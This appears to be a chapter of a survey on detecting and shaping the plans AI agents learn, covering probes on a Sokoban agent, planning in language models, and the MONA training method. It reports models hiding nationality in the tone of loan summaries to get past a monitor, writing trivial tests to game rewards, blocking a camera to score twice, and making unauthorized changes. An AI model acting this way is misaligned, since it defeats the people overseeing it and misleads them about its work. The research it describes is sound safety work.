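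Someone has to think of the other goal before they can design a behavioural test that separates it from the intended one. The test with the permeable wall settled one question about the CoinRun agent, but only because the researchers already suspected that the wall mattered. Inspecting the network's internal workings may give researchers hints about which other goals to test for.

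## Reading and shaping the plans an agent has learned

Behavioural tests expose a wrong goal only after the agent has acted on it. If an agent plans its steps in advance, someone could in principle check the plan before it has any effect, as Soteria does with plans that an agent writes as programs. But a learned plan may exist only as numbers inside a network.

### Probing a network for a plan

A neural network turns its input into an answer through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a very simple classifier that predicts some fact from those numbers. If g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights for the possible answer k, the probe calculates a score for each answer and picks the highest:

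score(k) = wₖᵀg

Researchers train the probe on recorded runs for which they know the right answers, and leave the network unchanged. Because the probe can do little by itself, accurate predictions suggest that the network had already computed the answer.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game or a search procedure. Each of its three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these memories three times before each move, in steps the researchers call ticks.

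For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if either ever happened. The right answers depend on the rest of the game, so the researchers took them from recorded games, using 3,000 to train the probes and another 1,000 to test them. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read only the board. Reading the neighbouring squares' memory as well hardly helped, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

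When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, several at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. In some games the network first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for its first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, the probes' predictions became more accurate. Pausing before acting could therefore improve both the network's plan and an observer's view of it.

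### Changing the plan

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched what the player did.

Adding wₖ to a square's activations raises the score for answer k. Suppose a square had only two activations, (3, 1), and the weights were (1, 0) for "right" and (−1, 2) for "never". "Right" scores 3 and "never" scores −1. Adding the weights for "never" changes the activations to (2, 3), so "right" now scores 2 and "never" scores 4. If the network uses these activations to plan, it should now avoid the square.

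The researchers designed 25 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, then rotated or mirrored them to make 200. Another 200 levels had a short and a long route for one box. The network normally took the short route. The researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size.

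| Test on the third layer | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long way | 98.8% | 27.8% (standard deviation 37.9) |
| Player pushes the box the long way | 80.6% | 4.1% (standard deviation 5.4) |

The first comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the random probes' results varied enormously. Some of them must have worked quite often, perhaps because any disturbance along the short route can divert the player from it. The second test has a lower success rate but is more convincing, because random changes almost never worked. In the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route before the player had finished following that route.

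Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in an agent playing a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

This plan was unusually easy to read because the network receives the whole Sokoban board as input, its memory has the same shape as the board, and five answers per square are enough to describe a route. An office agent's plan might involve a colleague's reaction to an email, and a researcher would have no similar grid for working out where to look for that or what the possible answers are. Even in Sokoban, the probes show only what the network is about to do. If the route to the pharmacy were also the route to the end of the corridor, the plan would look the same whichever destination the agent was pursuing, so the identification problem remains.

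### Planning inside language models

Most research on hidden plans in language models uses much smaller tasks, such as finding a rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes planning, in which the model selects a rhyming word in advance, from improvisation, in which it writes word by word and chooses a rhyme only at the end. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active inside the model before it began the second line. When researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line.

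*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for saying that a language model plans. The model's representation of a future word must cause it to produce that word, and must shape the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The two smallest Qwen-3 models they studied always wrote "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off the internal features for the planned word made successful models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features fivefold made failing models better at it.

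The planned word comes almost immediately in that task. When the same models completed rhyming couplets, the larger ones produced a rhyme more than half the time. They often identified a rhyming word early, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that they chose the words before it to lead up to it.

A larger comparison shows how misleading a probe can be on its own. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studied Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, about eight words or word fragments before the model wrote it. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer. The largest Qwen and Llama models almost never switched, because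 they continued to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line and didn't use the copy at the line break.

The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other two models is much larger than that uncertainty. An unused copy might still work as an alarm, since it predicts what the model will write. But it would be useless for changing the plan, and it could stop predicting the output if the model's real source of information changed.

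*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Its apparent disagreement with Ma and Rui may partly be about where a plan has to be located to count as one. *What's the plan?* looks for the rhyme at the end of the first line, while Ma and Rui ask whether it has moved from the last word to the line break.

These experiments show that language models can prepare for a word they haven't written yet. They don't come close to showing that anyone can find an agent's plan to delete a series of meetings. The models tested were much smaller than the ones companies now use as agents, so the experiments also don't show that larger models lack such plans.

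### What an agent's choices reveal

Researchers can learn some things about an agent's planning without inspecting the network's internals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, a model of its environment can be recovered from its choices.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. For a given current state and action, the probability P of each next state never changes, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal in temporal logic, which is either a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach the pharmacy, then eventually reach the base", or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent always picks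 the same action in the same situation.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the allowed failure rate. If so, a tester can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

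Suppose a hospital lift arrives promptly 70% of the time and the robot's δ is 0.2. If the robot can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.07. A depth of 401 lowers that limit to 0.04.

To extract the model, the tester offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In both, the robot calls the lift ten times, returning to the start after each attempt. The first goal is met if the lift arrives promptly at most r times, and the second if it arrives promptly more than r times. The tester raises r from 0 to 10 and checks which goal the robot's action serves.

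If each lift has a 70% chance of success, "more than 6" has a 65% chance, so the robot should choose the second goal at r = 6. "More than 7" has only a 38% chance, so the robot should switch to the first goal at r = 7. From a switch at 7, the tester can infer that the probability of a successful lift is within about 0.05 of 0.7. More attempts would narrow this range, and an imperfect robot would make the switching point less exact.

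Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents did not meet the theorem's assumptions, because each failed completely at some goals. As the agents learned to handle deeper goals, the average error of the extracted model still fell at about the rate the theorem predicts.

A model like this could help someone check a plan by simulating its effects. But the bound is weak for rare events. If the lift stops between floors once in 1,000 calls, then with the same robot and a depth of 101 the error can be 0.005, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to six times the true rate. The requirement that every state be reachable from every other also excludes permanent damage, which is the outcome that most needs checking before the agent acts. An office agent also can't see everything that matters,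 such as whether a colleague has read a cancellation notice.

The method recovers what the agent has learned about the consequences of its actions, not what it wants. The tester supplies the goal, and the theorem assumes that the agent pursues it. If a robot heads for the end of the corridor whatever goal it receives, the assumption fails and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will work. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Strictly, the method recovers the environment's true probabilities. Recovering the agent's own beliefs requires a different assumption, that its choices are nearly optimal by its own model.

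### Stated plans and written reasoning

It would be much easier to ask the agent for its plan, or to read the reasoning that many language models write before they act. This works only if the agent then follows the plan it gave, and if its written reasoning includes the considerations that led to the action.

Asking a model to judge or list actions in advance does not reliably show or control what it will do. The models Pochampally tested asked the user less often when they could act than when they only judged a proposed action, and GPT-5.4 still made unauthorized changes in SABench when told to list its intended changes first. Written reasoning can also be incomplete. In Thaman's tests, more than a quarter of the exploits had no explicit rationale, even in models whose reasoning was visible.

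Training can also produce text that passes inspection while carrying hidden information. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) showed this with simulated loan applications. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A second model penalized any reference to nationality in the rewritten text, including indirect ones. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

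After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model incurred almost no penalties, but it scored higher than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its decisions became much worse. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the gap as a very low debt-to-income ratio. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income" and called for careful consideration. Each summary looks reasonable until the two are compared.

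The model learned to encode nationality in its tone because of the reward for its final decision, not because the monitor penalized it for mentioning nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded the information in its tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the training began.

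Farquhar and colleagues warn against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. In their example, an agent tasked with making money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If the developer uses the scanner's verdict as a reward, the agent may learn to hide the code by compressing it instead of giving up the plan. A monitor that isn't used in training doesn't create that incentive.

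OpenAI reported in September 2026 that written reasoning had become a less reliable basis for monitoring in GPT-6 Astra. The experiments on rhymes are somewhat more reassuring, because a model that can plan only a few words ahead internally has to write a long plan down somewhere. But nobody has shown that this limit applies to the largest current models.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

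If a monitor might miss a bad plan, a developer can try to train the agent so that it has less incentive to learn one. Farquhar and colleagues propose one such method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if the rewards that follow it are high, even when they arrive many steps later. This is how an agent learns to prepare for the future, and also how it learns that an early step can make a later check easier to pass. In MONA, training takes account only of the reward for the action itself. That reward has two parts:

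r(s, a) = rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The approval rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Approval resembles the process scores that some judges give, except that here it trains the agent. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a research team. It can take any amount of time, but must make its estimate without seeing how things turned out.

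The agent still works through the whole task step by step and can learn long plans. It learns them from the overseer's judgment of what will be useful, so it has no incentive to learn a sequence of steps whose purpose the overseer can't see.

In the first of the paper's three test environments, a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A language model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they are thorough. Suppose easy and thorough tests both score 0.9, and the model's code then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total score, which favours easy tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA trains the first step on the score for the tests alone, which is 0.9 either way, so the model gains nothing by making its second step easier.

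As expected, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests under ordinary training. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. When trained with MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code. The model was again Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the researchers had told it to program badly so that training would have something to improve.

In the second environment, the loan task, the model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions. In both tasks, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether training passed the later reward back to the earlier step.

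The third was a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when a box goes in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can score twice. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second box raises the total score even if it takes 50 more steps. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data the researchers released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games. The MONA agent never did this, and it completed the task as intended in 99.9% of games.

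### Where the approval comes from

The approval in the grid came from a policy that already behaved as the researchers wanted, so the 99.9% result is for an overseer who knows the right answer. The researchers also added random errors to the approval. Even with large errors, they could find a setting where the agent performed well without cheating, though the agent sometimes had to look a few steps ahead. Looking further ahead made cheating more likely.

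The method's safety depends on the overseer predicting an action's results rather than measuring them. A developer might prefer to measure them by letting another model finish the task and checking the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, using a copy of the model that no longer learned. The agent cheated again by writing summaries whose tone led the copy to make the profitable decision, and it received approval for doing so.

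Heath replaced the perfect approval in the grid with two small models trained on recorded games to recognize intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run with these models, the agent never cheated, but it did what was intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training (1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original). An agent that usually fails at the task will also fail at a cheat that takes more skill, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

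MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that contains the expected answer to every test. If an office agent can cancel a series of meetings with one action, the overseer has to recognize the problem in that action. The researchers therefore advise developers to choose steps too small to do unacceptable harm on their own. The agent still has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer, and it is not guaranteed to have learned the overseer's goal. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge that an agent with a different goal might choose a step that commits its later selves to pursuing that goal.

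### Good plans that nobody would approve

The main objection to MONA is that it also keeps agents from learning some good plans. In a 2016 game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

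Farquhar and colleagues think this drawback is worth accepting for systems far more capable than people. They argue that Go has a perfectly specified goal, so a strange move that wins is a good move. But when the reward may be wrong, a strange plan with a high score could be a discovery or an exploit, and the overseer often can't tell which. The agent can still use plans the overseer wouldn't have thought of, because recognizing a good idea is usually easier than having one. It can also explain an unfamiliar plan before the overseer scores it, although this gives it another opportunity to mislead.

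Another worry, raised in the discussion below the blog post, is that an agent whose overseer never sees results may learn actions that look good and achieve nothing. The reply was that mistakes needn't accumulate. If the overseer approves a click on the wrong link while the agent is booking a restaurant, the overseer can see the wrong page at the next step and approve going back. That would make the agent slow, but not useless. This is a reasonable expectation for booking a table, but it is less reassuring for actions the agent can't undo.

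The paper did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and that better monitoring should come first. Since then, agents at OpenAI have spent days trying to get a scorer to accept their cheats, which makes it harder to rely on detection alone. Whether MONA would have prevented this is unknown, because its tests with language models had only two steps and its longer test used a grid of 16 squares.
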